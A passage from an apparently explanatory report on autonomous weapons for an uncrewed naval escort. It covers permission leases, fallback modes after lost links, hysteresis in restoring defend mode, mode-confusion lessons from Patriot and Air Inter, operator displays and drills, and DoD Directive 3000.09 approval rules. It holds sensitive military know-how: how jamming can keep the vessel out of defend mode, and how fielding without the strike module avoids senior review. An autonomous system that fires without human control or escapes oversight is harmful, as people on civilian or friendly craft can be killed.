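| Shots | Two missiles in total | Two interceptors at each contact, with no overall total |
| Targets | A listed class of large warship | Missiles and drones |
| Required condition | No civilian vessel recognised in the area | An operator at the console |
| At expiry | No new launches, and a move to track-and-propose mode | Fewer kinds of target, but no change of mode |

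In strike mode, each renewal needs the same two approvals as the first lease and a new search of the area and belt. Three renewals bring the total to two hours, for which the simple formula gives a 4% chance of a wrong attack with no checks. The checks, the civilian condition and the searched belt should lower that chance, but nobody can say by how much without data from real waters.

These limits make strike mode much less useful when the link is down. Half an hour would be far too short for a navy that wanted the vessel to hunt alone for a day behind enemy jamming. But a full day in strike mode would carry a 38% chance of a wrong attack on the same figures, and headquarters could not call off the vessel if a ferry appeared. If the navy needs a whole day, it should find an area with no civilians or use another weapon.

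Defend mode has no overall shot limit because an enemy could use up the limit with cheap decoys and then send the real missiles. The mode's lease ends when the watch changes so that the incoming operator has to learn what is in the air and on the water before renewing it.

When the defend lease ends, the vessel stays in defend mode but the gate narrows what it may shoot at without approval. It still fires by itself at anything flying towards the convoy faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 50 metres, since airliners do not fly like that. It needs approval to fire at slow drones and uncrewed boats, which are easier to confuse with something harmless. An alarm alerts both the operator and the commander that the lease has ended, and either can restore the full permission if the commander's advance authorisation is still in force.

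If the lease ends during an attack, the full permission continues until no threat has approached for ten minutes, and then narrows. An enemy could prolong it by sending decoys, but that is less dangerous than making the crew approve shots one at a time against a swarm of drones. The remaining weakness is that a friendly fighter returning low and fast towards the convoy would meet the conditions for automatic fire even after the lease had ended. An operator would have to block fire at it in time to save it.

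## Losing and regaining permission when links or sensors fail

A lease ends on schedule, but a radio link or a radar can fail at any moment, often because an enemy is jamming it. Without the link, the operator may be unable to call off the escort, and without the radar, the escort may be unable to distinguish a warship from a ferry. The safety monitor can detect the failure and switch the vessel to a fallback mode, but the designers must decide what counts as a failure, what the vessel may do afterwards, and what has to happen before it regains its earlier permission.

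Even a lost link is hard to define. Suppose the supply ship sends the escort a short message every second, and one in ten goes missing in ordinary conditions. If the vessel treats the link as lost after three misses in a row, it will raise a false alarm about three times an hour. Waiting for five misses in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every 31 hours. These illustrative figures assume that messages go missing independently. Real losses tend to cluster, so a navy would have to measure losses on its own link. The messages also need signatures and serial numbers, as orders do. Otherwise an enemy could replay old messages while jamming everything else, and the vessel would treat the link as working even though its operator could not reach it.

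### Four responses to a lost link

| Response | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | The vessel leaves the area where it could do harm, and the navy gets it back | It abandons the supply ship, and an enemy can send it home by jamming |
| Hold position | The crew knows where to find it | A stationary vessel is easy to hit or capture |
| Continue in a lower mode | It stays useful without using force by itself | Whoever the higher mode was protecting loses that protection |
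| Continue as authorised | Jamming gains the enemy little | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack |

How the escort should respond to a lost link depends on which of its five modes it is in. In transit and observe modes, the vessel can carry on, because neither mode allows force, and store its reports until the link returns. In track-and-propose mode, it can keep following contacts, but new proposals have to wait. An attack that the operator approved just before the link failed is a borderline case, because a person chose the target but can no longer withdraw the approval. The navy might let such an approval stand for one minute, for that contact only.

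In strike mode, the vessel should drop to track-and-propose mode as soon as the link is lost. A navy could instead let the vessel stay in strike mode until its lease expires if the area has just been searched, but a commander who then learned of a ferry there could not order the vessel to stop. Strike mode is still useful when it requires a link, because it can work over a link too weak for an operator to approve every shot. Approving an attack requires camera pictures, while an order to stop takes only a few bytes.

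Defend mode is the hardest case, because returning, holding fire or dropping to a lower mode would all leave the supply ship exposed. The best compromise is probably for the escort to stay in defend mode but use the shorter target list that applies after the defend lease ends. With the link down, no operator could stop the escort from firing at a friendly fighter that matched the list, so the supply ship should warn friendly pilots away as soon as the escort stops answering.

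### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to build weapons that can continue an authorised mission after losing contact with their operators, and some drones in the war in Ukraine can already do so. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets.

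Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, may go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that can circle while it looks for a target and then dive into it. The V2U can work where radio control is impossible, and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. This description comes largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so it needs independent confirmation.

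The American Switchblade 600 is a more modest example. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. This onboard guidance, known as terminal guidance, makes late jamming much less useful to the defender, and the operator loses only the chance to call off the attack in its last moments.

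These cases show why a permission table needs two entries for a lost link, one for finishing an attack on a target that a person has chosen and one for choosing another target, which is a much broader permission. They are individual cases, so they do not establish how many drones on either side work this way or how often they hit the right target.

### What the 2012 directive required and the 2023 directive omits

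The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

A weapon had to meet the rule to go through the ordinary approval process. One that did not could still go to three senior officials for special approval, so the rule did not ban outright weapons that choose targets after losing contact.

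The 2023 version omits the rule. If designers intend a weapon to pick new targets when its link fails, the Department of Defense now counts that as an autonomous mode, so the weapon normally needs senior review, much as it did before.

The change matters more when nobody intended the behaviour. Suppose a navy builds an escort without a strike mode, but a software fault makes it select and attack boats by itself whenever it loses contact. Under the 2012 text, the vessel plainly breaks a specific design rule. Under the 2023 text, it breaches only general duties, such as making the system robust enough to minimise failures, so testers no longer have a clear requirement to test against.

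The omission attracted little attention. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and promised to comment only on the most significant changes. Yet his note on the paragraph that once held the rule does not mention the missing sentence. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's own news report, says the core of the directive "remains unchanged". The department also kept its list of possible causes of failure, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. That list includes degraded communications and, according to the 2012 text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

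A small change of wording made the policy stricter. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended must now end it or "obtain" more operator input, whereas the 2012 version let it "seek" that input. A jammed weapon can seek input without receiving any, so the newer wording, read literally, requires it to end the engagement.

The 2023 directive also relaxed the rules for defensive weapons on vessels like the escort. Scharre explains that the old version required people to be at the same site or on the same platform as a supervised autonomous weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the department can put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel without senior approval. With nobody aboard, people can no longer supervise the weapon if the link fails.

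Under the department's definitions, a supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end an engagement even during a system failure, and system failures include degraded communications. If the escort keeps firing in defend mode with no link, it is debatable whether it is still an operator-supervised weapon or has become one that needed senior review. A plain rule on lost links would settle the question, and the department will have regular chances to add one because the White House has ordered annual reviews of the directive.

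### Cutting permission quickly and restoring it slowly

The return of a signal can be as dangerous as its loss. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation and, correctly, its permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target's track steadies for a few seconds, and full permission is restored at once. An enemy who can cause these brief recoveries has some control over when the weapon may fire.

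Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues that a system's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". This rule is not a tested standard, and his article reports no trial of it. He would let the numbers vary by weapon and mission but require every system to follow the same process.

The designers begin by listing the evidence that each class of action needs. For the escort, part of the list might look like this:

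| Action | Evidence the gate needs | What the vessel may still do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Move | A position estimate and a radar picture of nearby ships | Move slowly, using whichever of the two still works |
| Track | Fresh radar or camera data | Report the last known position, marked as old |
| Fire at a missile | A fresh track of something fast and low, heading for the convoy | Sound the alarm and aim its sensors at the contact |
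| Fire at a warship in strike mode | A position inside the marked area, a class that radar and camera agree on, no civilian vessel recognised, and a working link | Follow the warship |

When a required piece of evidence fails, the gate immediately removes the permissions that depend on it and leaves the others in place. Sometimes it can shrink a permission instead of removing it. Suppose the vessel loses satellite navigation and its backup position estimate drifts by up to one kilometre an hour. After half an hour, the gate can move every edge of the marked area inward by half a kilometre, so that the position error does not lead the vessel to attack from outside the original area.

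Permission returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these. Independent confirmation matters most when an enemy may be faking the evidence. A false satellite signal can look healthy for an hour, so waiting does not help, but a radar fix on a known stretch of coast could expose it.

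Oktenli would also tie the restored permission to the evidence that justified it. Suppose radar and camera agree that contact 17 is a hostile drone boat, and the vessel regains permission to fire at it. If the contact then passes behind a fishing boat and the tracking software confuses the two, the permission should lapse because the track it depended on has changed. A new version of the model or a new navigation fix should also trigger a fresh check.

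Oktenli lists the sensor frame among the things whose change should end an authorisation. Taken literally, this would end every permission before it could be used, because a camera produces many frames a second. A workable gate would compare each new frame with what would be expected from the earlier evidence, and cancel the permission only if the contact had jumped, changed shape or disappeared.

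### A worked trace

A score that hovers near a single threshold can switch permission on and off repeatedly, as in an unlatched design. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for switching on than for staying on. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so the boiler does not switch on and off every few seconds around 20.

Suppose the escort's radar produces a confidence score once a second, and the vessel drops from defend mode to track-and-propose mode when the score falls below 0.8. The single-threshold rule restores defend mode as soon as the score is back at 0.8. The hysteresis rule restores it only after the score has stayed above 0.9 for five seconds. These figures are illustrative.

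| Second | Score | Single threshold | With hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | Defend | Defend |
| 2 | 0.78 | Track and propose | Track and propose |
| 3 | 0.82 | Defend | Track and propose |
| 4 | 0.79 | Track and propose | Track and propose |
| 5 | 0.91 | Defend | Track and propose |
| 6 | 0.77 | Track and propose | Track and propose |
| 7 | 0.76 | Track and propose | Track and propose |
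| 8 | 0.81 | Defend | Track and propose |
| 9 | 0.79 | Track and propose | Track and propose |
| 10 | 0.84 | Defend | Track and propose |
| 11 to 15 | 0.93 | Defend | Track and propose |
| 16 | 0.93 | Defend | Defend |

In the first ten seconds, the single threshold causes eight mode changes and hysteresis causes one. Without the five-second wait, the score of 0.91 at second 5 would have passed the higher threshold and restored defend mode just before the score fell again.

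However, hysteresis lengthens the gap in the defence. The vessel is out of defend mode for 14 seconds in total, compared with 5 seconds with the single threshold. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 2.7 kilometres in the extra 9 seconds.

Whether the vessel regains defend mode in time depends on the missile's speed. In the earlier example, the radar detected a missile at 15 kilometres, leaving 35 seconds before the vessel had to fire. If that missile appears at second 2, the vessel regains defend mode with 21 seconds to spare. A missile twice as fast leaves only 12.5 seconds, so the permission returns too late. Cutting the wait from five seconds to two would restore defend mode 11 seconds after the faster missile appears, just in time.

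The single threshold is worse than its 5-second total suggests, because the vessel cannot fire during a changeover. If each changeover took two seconds, eight would take 16 seconds, and the vessel might never finish one before the next began.

Strike mode can be restored far more slowly because a delay there rarely leads to deaths, so returning to it should take the same two approvals as entering it.

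Hysteresis only helps when the score is unsteady. A good decoy could hold the score at 0.95 for a minute, long enough for the vessel to regain its permission. This is a reason to ask for a second kind of sensor as well as a longer wait.

### When the enemy jams to disarm the vessel

If bad evidence reduces permission, an enemy can disarm the escort by spoiling its evidence. Oktenli answers that the enemy is attacking sensors and links anyway, and that keeping full permission would not defeat the jamming. Keeping it "simply converts uncertainty into permission", he writes. The designers should prepare a useful fallback mode before the mission. A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, track a target, relay data, move to a better position or return. A fallback mode might also let the weapon keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree.

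This reply is persuasive for strike mode. A jammed escort can follow an enemy warship and pass on its position when the link returns. Jamming does give the enemy some safety, since the escort will not attack on its own while it lasts, but that is better than having the escort attack ships it cannot identify.

It is much weaker for defend mode, because following a missile does not stop it. The narrower defend permission covers fast missiles but not slow drones, which need an operator's approval. An enemy can therefore jam the link and then send slow drones, leaving the supply ship with only its own sailors' weapons against them.

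Slow recovery also makes brief jamming more effective. Suppose an enemy jams the radar for one second in every five. The vessel loses defend mode about a fifth of the time under the single threshold. Under the hysteresis rule from the worked trace, it never regains defend mode, because the score never stays above 0.9 for five seconds. Oktenli warns that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. His remedy stops permission from returning too early during gaps in the jamming, but if the rule relies on waiting alone, an enemy can keep the vessel out of defend mode by repeatedly jamming the radar only briefly.

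The navy can reduce this problem by accepting other evidence instead of waiting. An infrared camera does not depend on radio waves, so if it detects something hot and fast where the radar last had a missile, the gate can immediately restore permission to fire at that contact. But fog or heavy rain could blind the camera on the day the enemy jams the radar. The escort and the supply ship are at most 15 kilometres apart, and a narrow radio beam or light signal between them would be harder to jam than an ordinary radio link.

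When jamming occurs, the vessel should sound an alarm and base its permissions on the remaining evidence. If the rules treated jamming as a sign of attack and gave the vessel more freedom, anyone with a transmitter could raise its permissions, including a friendly ship whose own jammer interferes with the escort's radar.

The commander can still decide in advance to accept more risk. If the authorities have closed the airspace around the convoy and no friendly drones are flying, the commander could authorise the escort to keep shooting at slow drones for ten minutes after it loses the link. That authorisation would depend on people having recently checked the sky, and it should lapse as soon as a friendly aircraft needs to pass.

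## Showing operators which mode is active

Even if the escort's permission table is correct and its gate works perfectly, the vessel can still sink a ferry because an operator has misread the mode. Suppose the vessel is in strike mode but the operator believes it is in track-and-propose mode. A ferry appears on the screen labelled "warship". The operator turns to the camera picture, planning to reject the proposal, but the vessel fires without waiting for an answer. The opposite mistake can also be fatal, because if the vessel has dropped out of defend mode and nobody has noticed, a missile may arrive while the whole watch waits for the vessel to shoot.

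Human-factors researchers call this kind of false belief "mode confusion". Operators may act as if another mode were active, as in the ferry example, or miss a change that the machine made by itself, as in the missile example. They may also know which mode is active but be wrong about what the machine will do next.

Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of human control over AI, and two of them apply to errors about which mode is active: how well the user understands the system's state and how well they can predict its behaviour. Both are matters of degree, so a crew with full formal control can lose much of it in practice if the display is poor.

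### Pilots and autopilot modes

Much of the research is on airliners, whose autopilots have many modes and can change some of them without a command from the pilot. In 1994, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods published a study of 20 experienced airline pilots using a simulator of Boeing 737 automation. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but many did not know what the automation would do in unusual, time-critical situations.

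In a 1995 paper, Sarter and Woods argued that people using simple machines tend to err by doing something that is wrong for the current mode, while people using more capable machines that change their own modes tend to err by doing nothing, because they have not noticed the change.

In a later simulator study, published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments far more than at the automation's mode labels. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice changes the automation made. A correct label in the corner of a screen is therefore weak protection against mode confusion, even for professionals.

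On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The autopilot could control the descent by angle or by rate, and pilots set both with the same knob. The display showed "−3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" for a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At 140 knots, for example, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 820 feet a minute. If the crew meant to set the angle but the autopilot was in rate mode, the aircraft would descend about four times as fast as they expected.

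The aircraft descended at roughly 3,300 feet a minute, but the French investigators could not establish why. They considered it likely that the crew had forgotten to change the mode, had not completed the change or had set the wrong value, and they could not fully exclude a fault in the control panel. Mode confusion is therefore a probable but unproven cause of the crash. The aircraft also had no ground-proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew in time. Airbus later changed the window to show the rate in four digits, so that the two settings no longer looked alike.

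### Two settings on Patriot

The closest military parallel is the Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most public information about its modes there comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and helped the Army investigate its shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

Whether a Patriot battery would fire depended on two separate settings, the engagement mode and the status of the launchers:

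| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launches at anything it classifies as a target, unless an operator stops it |

An order to make the launchers ready therefore prepared the battery for a decision in semi-automatic mode, but amounted to an order to fire in automatic mode if a target was already on the screen.

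According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where targets are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to control each step, and the Army changed its guidance afterwards. Operators in automatic mode had few ways to influence the system's decisions.

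### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

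The crew had about one minute to decide and fired on the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story.

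The British summary does not state which engagement mode the battery was in. It describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests a person made the decision. It also calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but the word here means it lacked its normal links to battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado case is therefore weak evidence of mode confusion, though it is good evidence of misplaced trust.

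### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Hawley writes, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before anything could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

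The official accounts are less specific. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC story, quotes the summary as stating that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were then launched. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) paraphrases the same summary as an order to launch two missiles. The difference matters because an order to launch would rule out confusion about the mode.

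The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, also reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but the board warns in its public summary that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

| Question | Central Command, as the press reported it | Defense Science Board's public summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the crews detect? | The jet, which two batteries and the command centre mistook for a missile | An aircraft that the system classified as a ballistic missile | A false track caused by radar interference |
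| What was the order? | To "launch status", or to launch | Not mentioned | To bring the launchers to ready |
| Why did the missiles fire? | Not explained, though crews violated procedures for obtaining launch status | No single cause, but operation was "largely automatic" | The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once a launcher was ready |
| Who was at fault? | No disciplinary action | No individual named | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted |

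Bringing the launchers to ready while the system was in automatic mode probably led to the firing. Hawley studied the shootdowns for the Army, and his version fits the quoted words "launch status" better than it fits the newspaper's paraphrase. But he published this account almost 14 years later, and neither official summary confirms that the launch was automatic, so his explanation should be treated as a well-informed interpretation.

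Hawley also leaves open whether the tactical director never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A command-post display of each battery's mode would help a director who did not know, but one who had forgotten would also need a warning when giving the order.

According to The Washington Post, reports from the two batteries also reinforced each other, making everyone surer that the missile was real. If interference caused the track, it may have affected both radars, in which case their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile.

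The Defense Science Board points out that Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. CBS-11 (2004), a Texas television station, reported hundreds of false missile tracks. But it also claimed that both aircraft appeared as ballistic missiles, which the British inquiry contradicts for the Tornado, so its figure needs better support.

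### Taking back control

A crew that notices the wrong mode in time still has to take control, and long quiet watches make that harder. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and are slow to notice and understand when something goes wrong. They also lose practice at the job the machine has taken over. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

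Experiments give this view some support. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation clearly improved performance in routine conditions and tended to reduce workload, but it also tended to leave people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The analysis summarised these effects largely by their statistical significance, so a navy can use it to predict the direction of the effects but not to reliably estimate the size of the loss.

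The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The escort makes that change when it switches from observe mode to track-and-propose mode, because proposing a target already suggests what to do. Crews may therefore start to lose track of the situation before the vessel has permission to fire on its own. As noted earlier, such findings may not carry over to larger systems.

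More recent experiments test whether people correct an AI adviser. In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants in a simulated drone task classified briefly shown images as enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the best informed. A short course on AI might therefore lead a crew to trust it more but not to use it more carefully.

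These tasks resemble combat only in part. Many laboratory participants are students or members of the public, with little training and no crewmates to contradict them, so a military crew could do better. But automation in an experiment often fails within an hour or two, while a real crew may see no failure for months and come to expect none. Laboratory participants also aren't exhausted from a week at sea, and no lives depend on their decisions. The experiments are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes people make than to how often they make them, and Hawley draws the same distinction about his whole field.

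### What the directive requires of the interface

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The interfaces must also give "transparent feedback on system status". In the April 2003 shootdown, by Hawley's account, the tactical director wrongly thought that someone still had to order the launch.

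The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a weapon's failure. If a confusing screen leads to an attack on a ferry, the navy should therefore treat the attack as a weapon failure as well as a possible mistake by the crew. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training and periodically review that training, along with tactics and doctrine, to make sure operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must also check the interface before fielding.

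These rules are sensible, but they do not explicitly require an alert when the machine changes its own mode, a preview of what a new mode will do or a display of the time left. They also set no measure for "readily understandable", so a screen that a rested operator can follow in a classroom might pass. The directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which may not include an officer at another post who orders a change of status. The escort's designers should give everyone with switching authority the same information about the mode as the operator at the console.

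They should do so before the navy accepts the vessel. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The Patriot case only partly fits this claim. Units improvised a new safeguard in the field by putting their launchers on standby, but that meant a routine order could fire a missile. A proper safeguard would have needed new software and displays.

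### Designing the escort's display

A crew has to remember more than the escort's five modes. Combined with the three weapons control statuses, the modes make 15 combinations, and the reduced target list after the defend lease ends adds more. Patriot's two settings made only four combinations, but according to Hawley, even those confused the tactical director.

The screen should therefore show in one line what the current settings together allow. In defend mode at weapons tight, the line could read "Fires without asking at missiles and drones identified as hostile." In track-and-propose mode, it could read "Does not fire unless you approve." The gate should produce this line from the permissions it is enforcing, because a behaviour module might report a mode that the gate has already changed.

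Modes also need to look different from one another. Colour helps, but roughly one man in twelve has some form of colour blindness, so each mode should also have its own words, shape and position on the screen. The control for strike mode should be physically separate from the one for defend mode, and no control should do different things in different modes, as the Air Inter knob did. Spoken orders should be equally unambiguous. A commander who wants the crew to prepare could order "prepare, do not fire" and avoid the word "ready" altogether.

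Unlike an airliner, the vessel is uncrewed, so if the link fails, the operator's screen may keep showing the last mode it received. If the vessel drops from strike to track-and-propose mode at that moment, the display is wrong until the link returns. The screen should show how old its information is, for example "Strike, last confirmed 40 seconds ago", and which mode the vessel should now be in under its rules.

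When the vessel changes mode by itself, it needs to sound a distinct alarm and show a message that stays until somebody acknowledges it. The message should include the lost protection and the cause, as in "Defend mode off: the vessel will not shoot at missiles. Cause: poor radar data", rather than just "Mode changed". Frequent changes would make the alarm useless, since crews soon ignore a noise that sounds every second. The delay before defend mode returns makes these changes less frequent, which helps the crew as well as the gate.

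The display should also count down the time left in a high-permission mode and state what happens at zero. "Strike: 6 minutes left, then your approval needed for every shot" is much more useful than a bare clock. In defend mode, the message should state which targets the vessel will still fire at by itself. Otherwise an operator might think all automatic fire stops when the lease ends. The display should show the number of shots left beside the time, because the permission ends when either runs out.

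### A preview and a useful confirmation

An operator can know a mode's rules without knowing what the system will do to nearby ships and aircraft. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that automatic ship-defence guns such as Phalanx, once switched on, also destroy friendly targets that match their preset criteria, such as speed and angle of approach. An operator may know that the gun is in automatic mode and still not realise that a returning helicopter fits those criteria.

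Before a switch into strike mode, the vessel can give the operator a preview by running the strike module with its outputs disconnected and listing every contact it would be free to attack. The preview has to use the strike module because another module may label contacts differently. If a ferry appears on the list, the operator can stop the switch. A similar preview in April 2003 might have warned the tactical director that the system would fire on one track as soon as a launcher was ready. The preview covers only the contacts present at the time, so it cannot replace the other limits on strike mode.

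The confirmation message should include the result. A bad message for the move from track-and-propose mode to strike mode would be:

> Change mode to STRIKE? OK / Cancel

It leaves out what strike mode does, how long it lasts and whether anything will happen at once. An operator who has pressed "OK" on a hundred harmless messages will probably press it again. A better message, with illustrative details, would be:

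> NOW: Track and propose. The vessel fires only if you approve.
>
> AFTER THE SWITCH: Strike. The vessel will choose and attack large crewed warships in area K. It will not ask you first.
>
> LIMITS: Two missiles. No launches after 14:30, 28 minutes from now.
>
> IT MAY FIRE IMMEDIATELY AT: Contact 31, 18 kilometres north-east.
>
> To switch, enter that contact's number. To stay in track and propose, do nothing.

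Typing "31" takes a second or two, and the operator has to read the most important line to do it. If no contact matches, the screen can prompt for the finishing time instead. If the operator does nothing, the vessel stays in the safer mode.

This message has about 70 words, so an operator needs nearly 20 seconds to read it. That is acceptable for strike mode, which already takes two approvals and several minutes. It would be too slow for defend mode, where the operator may have 37 seconds for the whole decision. There, the screen should already show the explanation next to the control: "Fires by itself at missiles and drones." The operator can then switch with one action and hear a short spoken notice of what the vessel is now allowed to do.

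### Drills for changes of mode

Even a good display needs a crew who have practised with it in difficult conditions. Hawley reports that Patriot training before 2003 measured success by whether crews could follow set procedures, and the Army's own inquiry criticised its "rote drills". The Army later added situations like the 2003 shootdowns to the training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training much. As of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

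Instructors should change the escort's mode without warning during an exercise and measure how long the crew take to notice. Suppose a missile appears while the vessel is out of defend mode, and the operator has 35 seconds before the vessel must fire. If the crew need 20 seconds to notice the mode and 15 to decide and switch, they use all of that time. In this illustration, a better alarm would help more than a faster switch because noticing takes the longest.

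Instructors can also stop an exercise and ask, "What will the vessel do about contact 12 if you do nothing?" The answer shows whether the operator can predict the mode's behaviour and not just read its label. Similarly, when a commander orders a switch into defend mode, the operator should reply with what the mode will allow: "Defend mode, vessel will fire by itself at two contacts." A commander who meant only to prepare can then correct the order. The exchange takes a few seconds, so crews should practise it until it is short enough to use under attack.

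The other people in the operation need to take part too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which commanded air defence for an American carrier group, shot down one of the group's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The ship had rejoined the group three days earlier and had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a senior officer blamed a lack of training together, among other failings. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* adds that a data link the force used had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the air-defence plan had not reached every unit.

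Neither account lists mode confusion as a cause. But the escort has the same weakness in defend mode, when it may fire by itself at a friendly aircraft that returns low and fast. Its crew should rehearse that situation with the pilots who will fly near the convoy, at least once with the data link switched off.

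## Testing and approving modes and the changes between them

Somebody has to decide that the escort is ready before crews can take it to sea. If it were American, senior Pentagon officials might have to approve it, and they would need test results for the changes between modes as well as for the modes themselves.

### Which uses need senior approval

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

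The exemptions depend on how the navy intends to use the weapon:

| Use of the escort | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking targets that an operator has approved | No, if the vessel has no autonomous modes | Semi-autonomous |
| Shooting down missiles and drones that threaten the supply ship | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against urgent or massed attacks on it |
| Shooting down missiles and drones that threaten the escort | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel |
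| Jamming drone control links | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Selecting and attacking crewed warships | Yes | No exemption fits |

The directive's exemption for protecting the supply ship covers only "time-critical or saturation attacks", while its exemption for protecting the escort has no such condition. An attack by a single slow drone might therefore qualify only for the second exemption, so the directive is oddly more permissive when the escort defends itself than when it defends the sailors on the supply ship.

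Strike mode makes the whole vessel subject to senior review, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for approval. Without it, the escort could probably avoid that review. A navy that needed the escort quickly could field it without the strike module on board and submit strike mode later as a modification. The convoy would then have its missile defence while officials reviewed strike mode.

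Commanders cannot avoid the review by using an exempt weapon for something else. If a commander sent the escort into an enemy harbour in defend mode to hunt drone boats, the escort would no longer be defending anything, so this use would need specific approval. The navy should also record, before development and again before fielding, why it thinks an exemption applies.

At the first review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans, including how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they need evidence that tests have covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that lawyers have finished their review, and that a monitoring regime is in place.

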